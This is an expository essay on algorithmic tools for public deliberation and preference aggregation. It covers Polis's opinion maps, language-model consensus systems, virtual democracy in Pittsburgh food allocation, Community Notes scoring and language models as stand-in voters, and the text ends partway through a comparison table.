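A map can be wrong about many individuals and still help a reader understand a large public. Polis is the best-documented tool for this purpose. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain how their software draws its map and what the map showed in Taiwan. Polis uses only the votes on a statement, not its words, so it does not confuse wording with stance the way text encoders do.

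### How Polis draws its map

Suppose six residents vote on four statements about traffic. Polis records an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0.

| | Widen the main road | Add bike lanes | Repair the potholes | Close Main Street to cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Hal | 1 | −1 | 1 | not seen |
| Ida | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Jo | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kit | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
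| Lee | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Hal never saw the last statement, so Polis fills the gap with the average of the other five votes on it, which is 0.2.

The next step, principal component analysis, finds the direction along which people's votes differ most. For each person, the software subtracts the average vote on each statement from that person's vote, multiplies the difference by a weight for that statement, and adds up the results to get a score. It chooses the weights that spread the scores out as far as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. Here the weights are about 0.59 for widening the road, −0.59 for bike lanes, 0.23 for potholes and −0.50 for closing Main Street. Gus and Ida score 1.86, Hal 1.26, Jo and Kit −1.50 and Lee −1.97. This axis accounts for 84% of the variation in the votes. Polis computes a second axis at right angles to the first and plots everyone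 on the two. Davide Grossi points out in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) that the technique wasn't designed for yes-or-no data like these.

Hal is closer to the centre than Gus and Ida only because he cast fewer votes. To offset this, Polis multiplies each person's position by $\sqrt{C/C_p}$, where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number that person voted on. For Hal the factor is $\sqrt{4/3}$, or 1.15, which moves him out to 1.45. In a real consultation Polis also drops most people with fewer than seven votes.

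Polis then uses a method called k-means to look for groups. It places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its people, and repeats until nothing changes. It tries two to five groups and picks the number with the best silhouette score, which is higher when people are close to their own group and far from the nearest other group. With six people, the software allows only two groups. Gus, Hal and Ida form one, and Jo, Kit and Lee form the other.

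Finally, Polis estimates how likely each group is to agree with each statement:

$$P(g,c)=\frac{1+A(g,c)}{2+N(g,c)}$$

Here $A(g,c)$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed with statement $c$, and $N(g,c)$ is the number in the group who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 start every estimate at one half, so that one or two votes can't push it to 0 or 1.

| Statement | Gus, Hal and Ida | Jo, Kit and Lee | Product |
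|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the main road | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Add bike lanes | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Repair the potholes | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Close Main Street to cars | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A statement is representative of a group if the group's members are much more likely to agree with it than everyone else is. The statement about widening the road represents the first group well, because its members are four times as likely as everyone else to agree. The product in the last column is the group-informed consensus, which is high only if every group tends to agree. The statement about potholes ranks first on this measure.

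Ranking by this product protects minorities in a way that counting votes doesn't. If all 900 members of one group back a statement and all 100 members of another reject it, the statement has 90% approval but a consensus score of about 0.01.

### What officials did with the results

The best-known use of Polis is a 2015 consultation on Uber by vTaiwan, a process that civic technologists set up to involve the public in Taiwan's rulemaking. The organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public, partly through Facebook advertisements. According to Small and colleagues, close to 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed statements they found unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and the software dropped people who had cast fewer than seven votes. The resulting map covered 98 statements and 1,238 people, which excluded about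 half of the statements and more than a third of the participants.

The map showed one group in favour of Uber and one against. Support for Uber explained most of the first axis, which captured 22% of the variation in the votes. The second axis, which seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation, captured 6.2%. The two-dimensional map therefore left out over 70% of the variation, though some of that was probably noise.

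The useful finding was that the two groups agreed on several points. Both wanted passengers to have liability insurance and wanted fair regulation. Nearly everyone, including taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport services generally. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but accepted that taxi service could be better. A fixed questionnaire that asked only about manners would not have shown what the groups agreed on, only that they were divided.

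vTaiwan's process continued with face-to-face meetings and responses from the responsible agencies. In 2016 the transport ministry created a new class of taxi that could take bookings through an app and didn't have to be yellow. Small and colleagues credit Polis with helping to produce national legislation, but they don't trace any ridesharing rule back to the map or report that officials had promised to act on it. The case is good evidence that a map can find terms acceptable to both sides of a dispute, and weaker evidence that the map changed the law.

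The Bowling Green consultation of 2025 was larger and had a much broader question. Its main advantage over an ordinary town hall was turnout. Doug Gorman, the county's chief executive, told the US public broadcaster PBS that a town hall might draw 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. Residents who voted online largely agreed on sidewalks, better-paid jobs and protecting farmland. They disliked the ideas of adding billboards along the interstate and branding the city an "AI capital". For the county's comprehensive plan, planners reorganised the results into ideas that different groups of respondents all supported, ideas that they all opposed and ideas that split them.

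The volunteers presented their nine priorities to the county's governing body in April 2026. Warren County calls them recommendations, and no one seems to have committed before the vote to carrying out particular ideas. Some, such as developing the riverfront, closely match the votes. Others, such as coordinating the region's marketing around one story, look more like the volunteers' own ideas. The plan also recommends working in five-year cycles with milestones after one and three years, which would at least let residents check progress.

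Polis votes don't provide enough evidence to call the results priorities. Small and colleagues say that Polis does less well at ranking options, and Polis doesn't record how important a statement is to each voter. For example, strong support for redeveloping the riverfront doesn't show whether people would prefer it to new sewers.

Gelauff recounts that in 2022 Austria ran five Polis conversations, with more than 5,000 people, alongside a national citizens' assembly on climate that met over six weekends. The conversations served as input for the assembly's members, who were already studying the subject together, so the assembly added a further step between the opinion map and policy.

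These cases are part of a wider trend. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a study with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, analyses 50 uses of AI in public participation from 22 countries. It divides them into nine types and finds that sense-making, translation and virtual assistants are among the most widespread. Most adoption is ad hoc or in pilot projects, and local governments are leading it. The OECD chapter *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* adds that participation often has little connection to decisions, and that participants may hear nothing about the results. Better maps don't fix that problem, and they could worsen it by making it easier to hold consultations that officials then ignore.

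### Statements written by a machine

Polis can only find common ground that somebody has put into a statement. Several newer systems use language models to write the statements instead, and Revel and Pénigaud explain how three of them work.

Remesh, which the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, is the tool most similar to Polis. Its software predicts the votes that participants didn't cast, with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80%. Remesh then selects opinions with high support across demographic groups that the organisers defined in advance. A language model condenses these into a few statements, experts review them, and participants vote on the results.

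Generative social choice, which Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces a slate of statements meant to include one that represents each large group. Suppose 100 people have each written down their views and the slate has room for five statements. A language model writes a statement intended to satisfy 20 of them, and another step predicts how each of the 100 would rate it. The 20 with the highest predicted ratings count as represented, and the process repeats with the other 80. Fish and colleagues prove that no group of 20 would all prefer the same missing statement to everything on the final slate. But this guarantee holds only if the predicted ratings are accurate. If the model is wrong about what a group of 20 wants, the slate can end up with nothing that represents them even though they appear to be satisfied.

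The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024, looks for one statement that a whole group can accept. Each participant first ranks some statements on an unrelated issue, and these rankings train a separate model of that person's preferences. Participants then write their opinions on the real question, and a language model drafts possible consensus statements. The personal models predict how each participant would rank the drafts. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options in pairs, combines these predicted rankings. Participants rank the top four drafts themselves. They then write revisions of the winning draft, and the machine drafts again.

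In the Habermas Machine, the participants' own rankings decide the outcome at the end of each round, which is an important safeguard. But they can choose from only four drafts, and poor predictions may already have eliminated the statement they would have liked best. A council that votes on a shortlist from a preference map is in the same position on a larger scale.

It isn't clear how much the more complex methods improve the results. Revel and Pénigaud report that participants in the work on generative social choice liked statements from one simple request to a language model about as much as those from the full method. The method for choosing among existing statements may matter more. Gelauff describes a 2024 randomised trial in which Venkat showed a nationally representative sample different summaries of a consultation. People felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice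 algorithm than by the one from Polis. But people can feel represented by a summary that is wrong about what everyone else thinks.

### Whether the groups on a map really agree

A preference embedding can also group people by what they wrote, before they vote. For these groups to help with sense-making, people in the same group should like each other's opinions more than the opinions of people in other groups.

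Blair and colleagues tested this on three Remesh discussions. They averaged the positions of each participant's comments to get one point per person, then used k-means to divide the participants into three, five, eight or ten groups. They compared how often members of each group approved of comments from their own group and from the others. Averaged over the 12 combinations of discussion and number of groups, the difference was 5.6 percentage points with the unchanged encoder, 6.7 with the encoder tuned on hard triplets and 6.6 with the projection learned from votes. When the researchers shuffled people between groups at random, the difference was never more than half a point.

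So the groups are real but weak. If people approved of 70% of the comments from other groups, they would approve of about 77% from their own. Someone looking at separate coloured regions on a screen could easily imagine a much deeper division. The differences were smallest in the discussion of the right to assemble, where they were at most 4.5 points because people approved of most comments whoever wrote them.

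The average for the projection hides a failure in the discussion of foreign intervention:

| Number of groups | Unchanged encoder | Tuned encoder | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 2.6 |

The projection is clearly best with three or five groups, but with eight or ten it does much worse than the unchanged encoder. An analyst who asked for eight groups would get them, but couldn't tell from the map that the members of a group agreed with each other hardly more than with people outside it.

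This also makes the projection's overall gain uncertain. Blair and colleagues describe the improvement as significant for both methods, but their detailed results support this only for the tuned encoder. It gains 1.1 points over the unchanged encoder (p = 0.016), while the projection gains 1.0 point (p = 0.38). Even the tuned encoder's result deserves some caution, because the 12 comparisons reuse the same three discussions. The projection also seems to have been trained on some of the votes in this test, which should have helped it. Blair and colleagues didn't include a comparison with groups drawn from votes, as in Polis, which would show whether using text loses anything when votes are available.

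### How a map shapes the agenda

None of these maps determines a decision, but officials and journalists use them to choose what to talk about next. Organisers and developers influence what the maps show in several ways.

One is the number of groups. The six residents in the traffic example would fit slightly better into three groups than two, with Lee alone in the third (the silhouette scores are 0.79 and 0.77). The consensus score for repairing potholes would then fall from 0.48 to 0.20, because Lee opposes it and would count as a whole group. Part of this fall occurs because multiplying by a third probability lowers every score. But although no votes would have changed, the score for potholes would also drop from 2.4 times the next-highest score to 1.6 times.

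Real consultations are also sensitive to this choice. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups in 112 Polis conversations from their final votes and got the same number as Polis in only 70. He found more groups in 33 and fewer in nine. The numbers differ because Polis updates its map from the previous version as votes arrive, so its result depends partly on the order of events. Gelauff doesn't claim his numbers are better, but reports on Polis conversations often lead with the number of groups as a finding about the public. Polis reported two groups in about three quarters of the conversations. Two is the fewest it looks for, so a public without any real division would normally still appear as two camps.

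The organisers' own statements also affect the map. In the median conversation Gelauff studied, organisers wrote 23 statements before voting began. Participants voted against these 29.4% of the time, compared with 17.0% for statements by other participants. Since the main axis follows the largest differences in votes, a few divisive opening statements could strongly influence what the public appears to be divided about. The taxi example suggests that an organiser could have found a split by opening with drivers' bad manners, or agreement by opening with improving taxi service.

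Organisers also decide which submitted statements to show. Across the conversations Gelauff could classify, they rejected about 45% of statements, although the rate in a typical conversation was lower. Participants don't learn whether their statement was accepted. Rejected statements got less support than others with as many votes, but mainly because more people passed on them. Moderators may have been removing statements that were unclear or that most people had no view on yet.

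The software chooses which statement to show each person next, and its usual rule favours statements that others have agreed with. According to Gelauff's calculation, a statement with ten agreements and no disagreements is 121 times as likely to be shown as one with ten disagreements and no agreements, if they are equally far from the centre of the map. With 30 votes each, the ratio is 961. This spares participants from reading unpopular ideas and helps common ground to emerge, but a statement whose first ten readers happen to oppose it may never reach the people who would have supported it.

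The choice of what to report can matter as much as any of these. Bridging means favouring statements endorsed by people who otherwise disagree, and Polis, Remesh and Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, all use some form of it. Revel and Pénigaud give an example in which 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of statement A, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of B. Ranking the statements by the lower of their two figures favours B. Multiplying the two figures, as Polis does, also favours B, by 0.105 to 0.08. B is the better bridge of the two, but only about a third of each party supports it, so an official who called it common ground would be misleading people.

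In their second, more extreme example, 100 Republicans all agree with each other, 100 Democrats all agree with each other, and the parties have nothing in common, except that one Republican and one Democrat agree on a couple of issues. A statement these two both support has 1% support in each party, while every party-line statement has 0% support in the other party. A rule that ranks statements by their lowest support in either party would put the view of these two people first and present it as representative of all 200.

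Whether this happens depends on the scoring formula and how many votes are missing, which few readers would think to check. If all 200 people vote on everything, the Polis formula avoids the problem because it adds 1 to each count, which gives a party-line statement a score of about 0.01 and the pair's statement only 0.0004. But most votes are usually missing. If only those two people have seen their statement, the formula estimates a two-thirds chance of agreement in each party and gives the statement a score of 0.44, far above everything else. An organiser can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of votes and a minimum level of support in every group before a statement counts as common ground. Choosing those minimums also shapes the agenda, because a small group's concerns will rarely qualify if the minimums are high.

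A statement can also pass every such test and still be useless. In *Probably Approximately Consensus*, Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a debate on AI in which everyone accepts that most past progress came from universities, but nobody was arguing about that. They suggest taking account of how much people discuss an issue, which would make a statement about open-source software more valuable than one about history. This would help, though it would also give more influence to whoever writes the most statements.

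### Returning to the statements and votes

The main safeguard against a misleading map is that readers can go back to what people wrote and how they voted. Beth Simone Noveck, a scholar of digital government, argues in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026) that every summary determines what officials learn and what is lost. She wants people to be able to trace a summary to its evidence and contest how it represents them.

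Polis is fairly transparent. Its code is public, and organisers can publish every statement and anonymous vote, including votes on statements that moderators later rejected. The conversations Gelauff collected contain over 180,000 such votes. With this data, a resident can check whether moderators rejected an idea, and a journalist can check a claim of broad support by counting the votes in each group. Gelauff used published data and code to find a bug in how Polis chose what to show people.

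He also found where the safeguard stops working. He couldn't reproduce the groups Polis reported, because the published files contain only the final map, which depends on all the earlier ones. The files also don't record what each participant saw or when moderators made their decisions. A reader can therefore check how many people supported a statement, but not whether the groups were divided correctly or whether the statement had a fair chance of being seen. He recommends that organisers run their own analysis after voting closes. They could also publish the map with two, three and four groups side by side, and describe as common ground only what holds in all three versions.

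A council member with one evening to prepare won't read 4,000 ideas, even with access to them, so each claim in a summary should link directly to the statements and vote counts behind it. Organisers could also add a random sample of the statements left out, to give readers a quick sense of what the summary doesn't cover. Neither the links nor the sample would reveal a question that nobody thought to raise.

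Predicted ratings weaken the safeguard further. If a resident disputes a Polis result, the organisers can show her the votes. They can't do this when a model has only predicted that she would rate a machine-written statement highly. They could compare the statement with what she wrote, but they would have to ask her to find out whether the prediction was right.

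## Systems that act on predicted preferences

In a virtual democracy, a learned model of each stakeholder votes in that person's place. People first compare some example cases, and software learns from their answers how each of them weighs the features of a case. For every new case, the software predicts how each person would rank the options, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that this is appealing because people don't have to find time to cast an informed vote whenever a new question comes up.

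### Sharing out donated food in Pittsburgh

The fullest trial of this idea took place at 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers call it when they have food that will soon expire, a dispatcher chooses a charity to receive the food, and a volunteer drives it there. On busy days each dispatcher handled over 100 donations. About 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations, partly because dispatchers tended to think of charities they had used recently. Sending food to the nearest charity saves volunteers time but favours wealthier neighbourhoods, because donors are often located there.

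Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year building models of 23 stakeholders: three employees, eight charities, six donors and six volunteers, one of whom was a married couple taking part together. Each participant began by comparing 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary charities. A pair might set a large pantry ten minutes away that received food last week against a small shelter 35 minutes away that had received none for two months. The software then found the weights that best explained the person's choices:

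$$U_i(x)=\beta_i\cdot x$$

Here $x$ lists the features of a possible delivery, such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation, and $\beta_i$ lists how much each feature matters to person $i$.

Participants could also write their own rules by giving points to each feature. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models. In a later session, 15 participants saw graphs of their learned model and their handwritten one, labelled only X and Y. A researcher went through every test case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's own answers. Ten chose the learned model to represent them and five chose their own rules.

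Full test results exist for 14 people, who each answered 50 new comparisons. The learned models matched 83% of their answers on average, with a range of 56% to 94%, and the handwritten rules matched 78% on average. One man chose his own rules even though they matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. He thought policy should come from principles, and he didn't trust his case-by-case answers.

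An employee found that she thought about daily problems such as travel time when making the comparisons, and about poverty and income when writing rules. The model learned from her comparisons therefore had different priorities from the one built from her rules, and she chose the learned model because she found it more realistic.

Eight participants dropped out before this session, mostly because their jobs or schedules changed. Their models stayed in the system, so more than a third of the virtual voters represented people who had never checked their models.

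To combine the models, the researchers used the Borda count and gave each stakeholder group a share of 100 votes. Participants had proposed the shares, which averaged 46 for employees, 24 for charities, 19 for volunteers and 11 for donors. Here is how an invented choice among three charities would work if everyone in a group agreed. A first place is worth two points per vote, a second place one and a third place none:

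| Group | Votes | Predicted ranking | Pantry | Shelter | After-school club |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 46 | Pantry, shelter, club | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Charities | 24 | Shelter, club, pantry | 0 | 48 | 24 |
| Volunteers | 19 | Shelter, pantry, club | 19 | 38 | 0 |
| Donors | 11 | Club, shelter, pantry | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | | 111 | 143 | 46 |

The shelter wins, although the employees prefer the pantry and hold 46 votes, nearly half of the total. But three employees share those votes, so one employee's model counts about as much as the models of five charities.

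The software showed a dispatcher the twelve highest-scoring charities, with each group's average ranking and the features that made a charity stand out, but the dispatcher made the decision. Kahng and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, describe a more ambitious goal, an algorithm that would "automatically make the decisions" the nonprofit faces most often. Almost all participants preferred to keep the dispatcher. One employee pointed out that a computer would never know that people at a certain charity love peaches and bake peach pies.

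### What the food test showed

Lee and colleagues ran the system on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done:

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per charity (0 is perfectly equal, 100 is one charity receiving everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of charities that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
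| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the models spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, with slightly shorter trips. These results are encouraging, but the researchers couldn't know whether a charity would have accepted a particular delivery or whether a volunteer would have agreed to drive it. They did exclude charities that were closed or didn't take that kind of food.

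It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from voting. Choosing charities at random gave an even more equal distribution, with a Gini index of 32. A simple formula that favoured nearby, poor and recently neglected charities might have done as well as 23 models, but Lee and colleagues didn't test one. Without that comparison, the results show only that software with a good list of features can improve on a busy dispatcher's memory.

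The effects on people are easier to attribute to participation. All the participants said that including several groups made the system seem fairer and increased their trust. Employees discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large charities, and that volunteers minded long drives less than the employees had assumed. One volunteer's trust in the nonprofit fell because the employees' models gave little weight to poverty and access to food. She also wondered whether other participants had put enough thought into their own models.

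The participants had volunteered for several hours of interviews, paid at $10 an hour, with researchers they came to know. One donor said he trusted the algorithm because he trusted the researchers. Lee and colleagues built no models for the clients who eat the food, partly because clients rarely know how it reaches them, and relied on charity staff to speak for them.

Lee and colleagues said their next step was a field trial. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng and colleagues call the system "implemented", but they don't report how often dispatchers followed it. Procaccia's spring 2026 lecture, *Social Choice and AI*, still presents it as a decision support tool, and the allocation results in the lecture come from the historical test. It is therefore uncertain whether dispatchers ever used the system routinely.

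### How the Borda count absorbs errors

The learned models got about one comparison in six wrong, so it matters whether the voting rule magnifies such errors or cancels them out. Kahng and colleagues looked for rules that would probably give the same result on predicted rankings as on people's true ones. They assume that each prediction is a randomly scrambled version of that person's true ranking, following a formula called the Mallows model:

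$$\Pr(\sigma_i\mid\sigma_i^*)=\frac{\varphi^{\,d(\sigma_i,\sigma_i^*)}}{Z}$$

Here $\sigma_i^*$ is the true ranking, $\sigma_i$ is the predicted one, and $d$ is the number of pairs of options that the two rankings place in opposite orders. The noise level $\varphi$ lies between 0 and 1, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With three options and $\varphi=0.5$, the predicted ranking is entirely right 38% of the time and completely reversed 5% of the time.

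Their theorem concerns two options, X and Y, where X has the higher average Borda score under people's true preferences. If the lead is large enough, then with $n$ voters

$$\Pr(\text{X stays ahead of Y})\ge 1-\varepsilon^n$$

where $\varepsilon$ can be any small positive number, though a smaller one requires a larger lead. The chance of a wrong order therefore shrinks exponentially as voters are added. An error in one person's ranking usually moves an option only a few places, and errors in different people's rankings tend to cancel.

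Rules that follow majorities between pairs of options have no such protection. Suppose 100 residents rank 11 projects. Fifty-five put a park first and a library second, and the other 45 put the library first and the park last, so the park beats the library by 55 to 45. If the models swap neighbouring projects 20% of the time, they get the order of the park and library wrong for about 11 of the 55, but almost never for the 45, who rank the two at opposite ends. The library then wins the predicted vote by about 56 to 44. The Habermas Machine applies one of these rules, the Schulze method, to predicted rankings.

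Under the Borda count, the library has 945 points and the park 550, so errors of this size can't change the order. But the library would win even with perfect predictions, although 55 residents rank the park first. The theorem shows that prediction errors rarely change the Borda winner when the lead is large, but it gives no reason to think that this winner is fairer than the majority's choice. A public that wants majority rule would have to accept more risk from prediction errors or ask people to vote.

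Kahng and colleagues put the accuracy of the Pittsburgh models at about 90%, but the average in the final test was 83%, and would have been only 86% if everyone had used whichever of their two models matched more answers. The unequal vote shares also make averaging less effective. By a standard formula for weighted averages, 23 models with those shares cancel random errors only about as well as 12 models with equal shares.

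The theorem's most important assumption is that errors in different people's predicted rankings are independent. This is plausible when software learns each person's weights separately, although the Pittsburgh models all used the same list of features and could all miss a factor that wasn't on it. A preference embedding uses one encoder for everybody. If a proposal's wording causes an encoder error, that error can shift thousands of predicted rankings in the same direction, and adding more residents won't cancel it. The theorem therefore offers little support for using embeddings unless researchers first measure how correlated their errors are.

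### The Moral Machine and permanent minorities

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier system that used virtual democracy on a far larger scale. Its data came from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. About 1.3 million people made 18 million comparisons, roughly 14 each. The researchers fitted a model to each visitor's answers, with weights for 23 features such as the number of children and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

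A car in an emergency can't consult a million models, so the researchers averaged all the weights into one model. The car would then choose the option with the highest score:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i,\qquad \text{choose the } x \text{ with the largest } \hat\beta\cdot x$$

Once a single model of this kind represents everyone, the common voting rules provably all select the same option. The choice of voting rule then makes no difference, but only because the model has already combined people's views by averaging them.

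The averaged model agreed with a Borda count over the individual models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Both figures compare choices derived from models, and nobody knows what the visitors themselves would have chosen. In simulations with known true preferences, the method picked the right winner 84% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92% with 100. Moral Machine visitors had made far fewer comparisons, and many had probably spent little time on them. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to average out. They also acknowledge that using gender or profession to decide who lives is contentious.

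The system was a proof of concept. In a real car, its decisions would bind passengers and pedestrians who had never visited the website, and nobody could override them in time.

Even when models predict preferences accurately, a minority can end up with nothing if the same majority wins every decision. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies rules under which a united group of 20% of voters would get its way on about 20% of decisions.

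One of these rules, Sequential Phragmén, divides a load among the supporters of each decision and always picks the option that would leave its supporters with the smallest load each. Suppose three residents always want road repairs, two always want parks, and each decision carries a load of one unit. The first repair gives each of its supporters a load of a third. A second would raise that to two thirds, while a first park would give each of its supporters only a half, so the park is next. After five decisions, the town has three repairs and two parks. The rule can be applied without knowing what the later decisions will be.

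Chandak and colleagues trained a model for each country in the Moral Machine data and had the models vote. When countries disagreed, proportional rules shared satisfaction more equally than one model trained on everyone's answers. This is an advantage for a town that chooses small projects every month. Proportionality is harder to accept in life-and-death decisions, where giving each group of voters its share of decisions could mean treating similar victims differently. It also can't help a minority that loses a single large decision.

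### Community Notes

Community Notes on X does act on a fitted model of opinion, at a scale none of these trials approached. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. The software decides which notes everyone sees by fitting this formula to the ratings:

$$\hat r_{un}=m+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

The predicted rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ has four parts. $m$ is a baseline for all ratings, and $i_u$ is higher for users who rate most notes as helpful. The product $f_u f_n$ is large when the user's viewpoint matches the note's. The fourth part, $i_n$, is the part of the note's appeal that shared viewpoint doesn't explain. The software learns viewpoints from patterns in the ratings rather than from questions about politics. It shows a note only if $i_n$ is high enough, and X has used 0.4 as its basic threshold.

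In a simplified example, helpful ratings count as 1 and unhelpful ones as 0. The baseline is 0.3, all users are equally generous, and each has a viewpoint of +1 or −1:

| | Helpful ratings at +1 | Helpful ratings at −1 | Overall | $f_n$ | $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note Q | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

For note P, the formula has to give 1 for users at +1 and 0 for users at −1, so $0.3+i_n+f_n=1$ and $0.3+i_n-f_n=0$, which gives $i_n=0.2$. Both notes have 80% approval, but only Q appears, because people on both sides found it helpful.

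In this example, the rule resists some organised groups but not others. If 100 more users at +1 rated P helpful, its $i_n$ would stay at 0.2, because the formula already attributes their approval to viewpoint. But two accounts that had first built up a record of rating like the other side could raise it to 0.45 and get the note shown. Blocking a note is easier because the accounts don't need to build up such a record. Five new users at +1 who rated Q unhelpful would lower its $i_n$ to 0.3 and hide it. The real software re-estimates everyone's viewpoint as ratings arrive, penalises extreme values and has further safeguards, so these numbers illustrate the weaknesses but don't show how large they are in practice.

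Most proposed notes never appear. A note needs enough ratings from people who usually disagree, so it may also appear after most readers have seen the post. This caution makes sense for a public label, but a council using the same rule would not act on any issue that still divided its residents.

Community Notes uses predicted ratings to interpret the ratings people actually gave, not to replace missing voters as virtual democracy does. Readers can ignore a note, and new ratings can remove it. The post's author, however, cannot veto the note and must either accept it or delete the post.

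### Language models as stand-in voters

The Pittsburgh models needed a fixed list of features, but a language model can read a description of a person and a ballot and fill in the ballot. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) tested this with data from 180 university students who had voted on a simulated budget for Zurich. The students had 60,000 Swiss francs to divide among 24 projects costing 5,000 or 10,000 francs each. The researchers gave GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 the same task, and in some runs added a short profile of a student's interests, home district and concern about cost.

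The models voted differently when the order of the projects or the type of ballot changed. Profiles reduced some of these biases and brought the votes closer to the students' own. Asking the models to reason about their interests first didn't improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues warn that the models may produce less varied collective results than people do. A city that used such ballots would have to decide how to order the projects, and that administrative choice could affect which ones won.

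*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) reports on over 50,000 simulated voters in 363 voting scenarios. The data came from three US national elections and a 2023 participatory budget in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents voted on local projects. The study measured how often a model and the person it represented ranked pairs of options in the same order. Agreement was 84.5% for the US elections, where the models could use people's political views to choose between two candidates. It was 28% for a practice ballot in Aarau and under 6% for the real one.

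The language models also changed their votes when the type of ballot changed. People's choices were 97% consistent between ballot types, compared with 72 to 76% for the language models with reported figures. Newer models would probably be more consistent, but they would still need informative profiles. Leaving out what people had said about kinds of projects reduced agreement more than leaving out any other information. An ordinary statistical model trained on the same traits did slightly better than the language models.

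The collective results matched the real ones much more closely than the individual ballots did. Average agreement was about 70% under two proportional rules. One of them, the method of equal shares, was the rule Aarau used. It gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it from their parts. Agreement was lower under a rule that funds the most popular projects until the money runs out, even when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

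Majumdar and colleagues conclude that language models could make results more representative by voting for people who would otherwise abstain. The evidence is indirect, because their "abstainers" had voted but gave survey answers that showed low digital skills, little political engagement or distrust of institutions. People who actually abstain may want different things, and they haven't filled in the survey the model uses to predict votes.

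A resident might also object to being told that a model represented her if it got almost every choice wrong, even if the town funded the right projects. The ballot it cast for her would have helped only by cancelling out errors in someone else's. In both studies the models' ballots were simulated, so nobody was bound by them or had to correct one before a deadline.

### AI representatives for shareholders

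*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes trying AI representatives in company votes. Many people own shares through funds, whose managers vote for them without knowing what each investor wants. Some managers now let investors choose a voting policy, but only 2% of those eligible did so in a pilot by Vanguard, a large American fund company. An AI representative would learn from an investor's answers and earlier votes to predict how she would vote on each proposal.

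The fund would add up the predictions in proportion to each person's investment:

$$\text{support for proposal }k=\sum_i v_i\,\pi_i(x_i,p_k)$$

Here $v_i$ is investor $i$'s share of the fund, $x_i$ is the system's information about her preferences, $p_k$ is the proposal, and $\pi_i$ is the predicted probability that she would support it. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round each probability to a yes or a no before calculating total support. Suppose one investor owns 60% of a fund and has a 55% chance of supporting a proposal, and another owns 40% and has a 10% chance. Support is 37% if the fund uses the probabilities and 60% if it rounds them. If the fund casts all its votes with the majority, it will vote for the proposal only if it rounds.

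Investors would get a notice of each vote with the reasons for it, and could correct their representative for future votes. Fulay and colleagues also suggest that representatives might eventually vote as investors would if they had time to study each proposal, though these predictions would be much harder to check. They call the representatives "incorruptible", which seems too strong because companies could test the wording of a proposal on similar software before submitting it.

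The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment or actual votes. It leaves open who would be legally responsible for a mistaken vote and whether investors would stop paying attention. Company votes are still a sensible place to test the idea, because investors could opt in, researchers could compare predictions with the votes some investors cast themselves, and anyone who disliked the system could move their money. However, the result would bind other shareholders and affect employees, who might have no representative.

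### What carries over to budgets and laws

The cases differ in ways that matter more than the software:

| System | Stakes of one decision | Repetition | Consent | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food rescue | A carload of food | Many times a day | Stakeholders volunteered, but clients had no say | The dispatcher can overrule it, and the next donation can go elsewhere |
| Moral Machine | Life or death | Rare for any one person | None from those in danger | Impossible |
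| Community Notes | A label on a post | Constant | Raters volunteer, but authors of posts don't | New ratings can remove a note |
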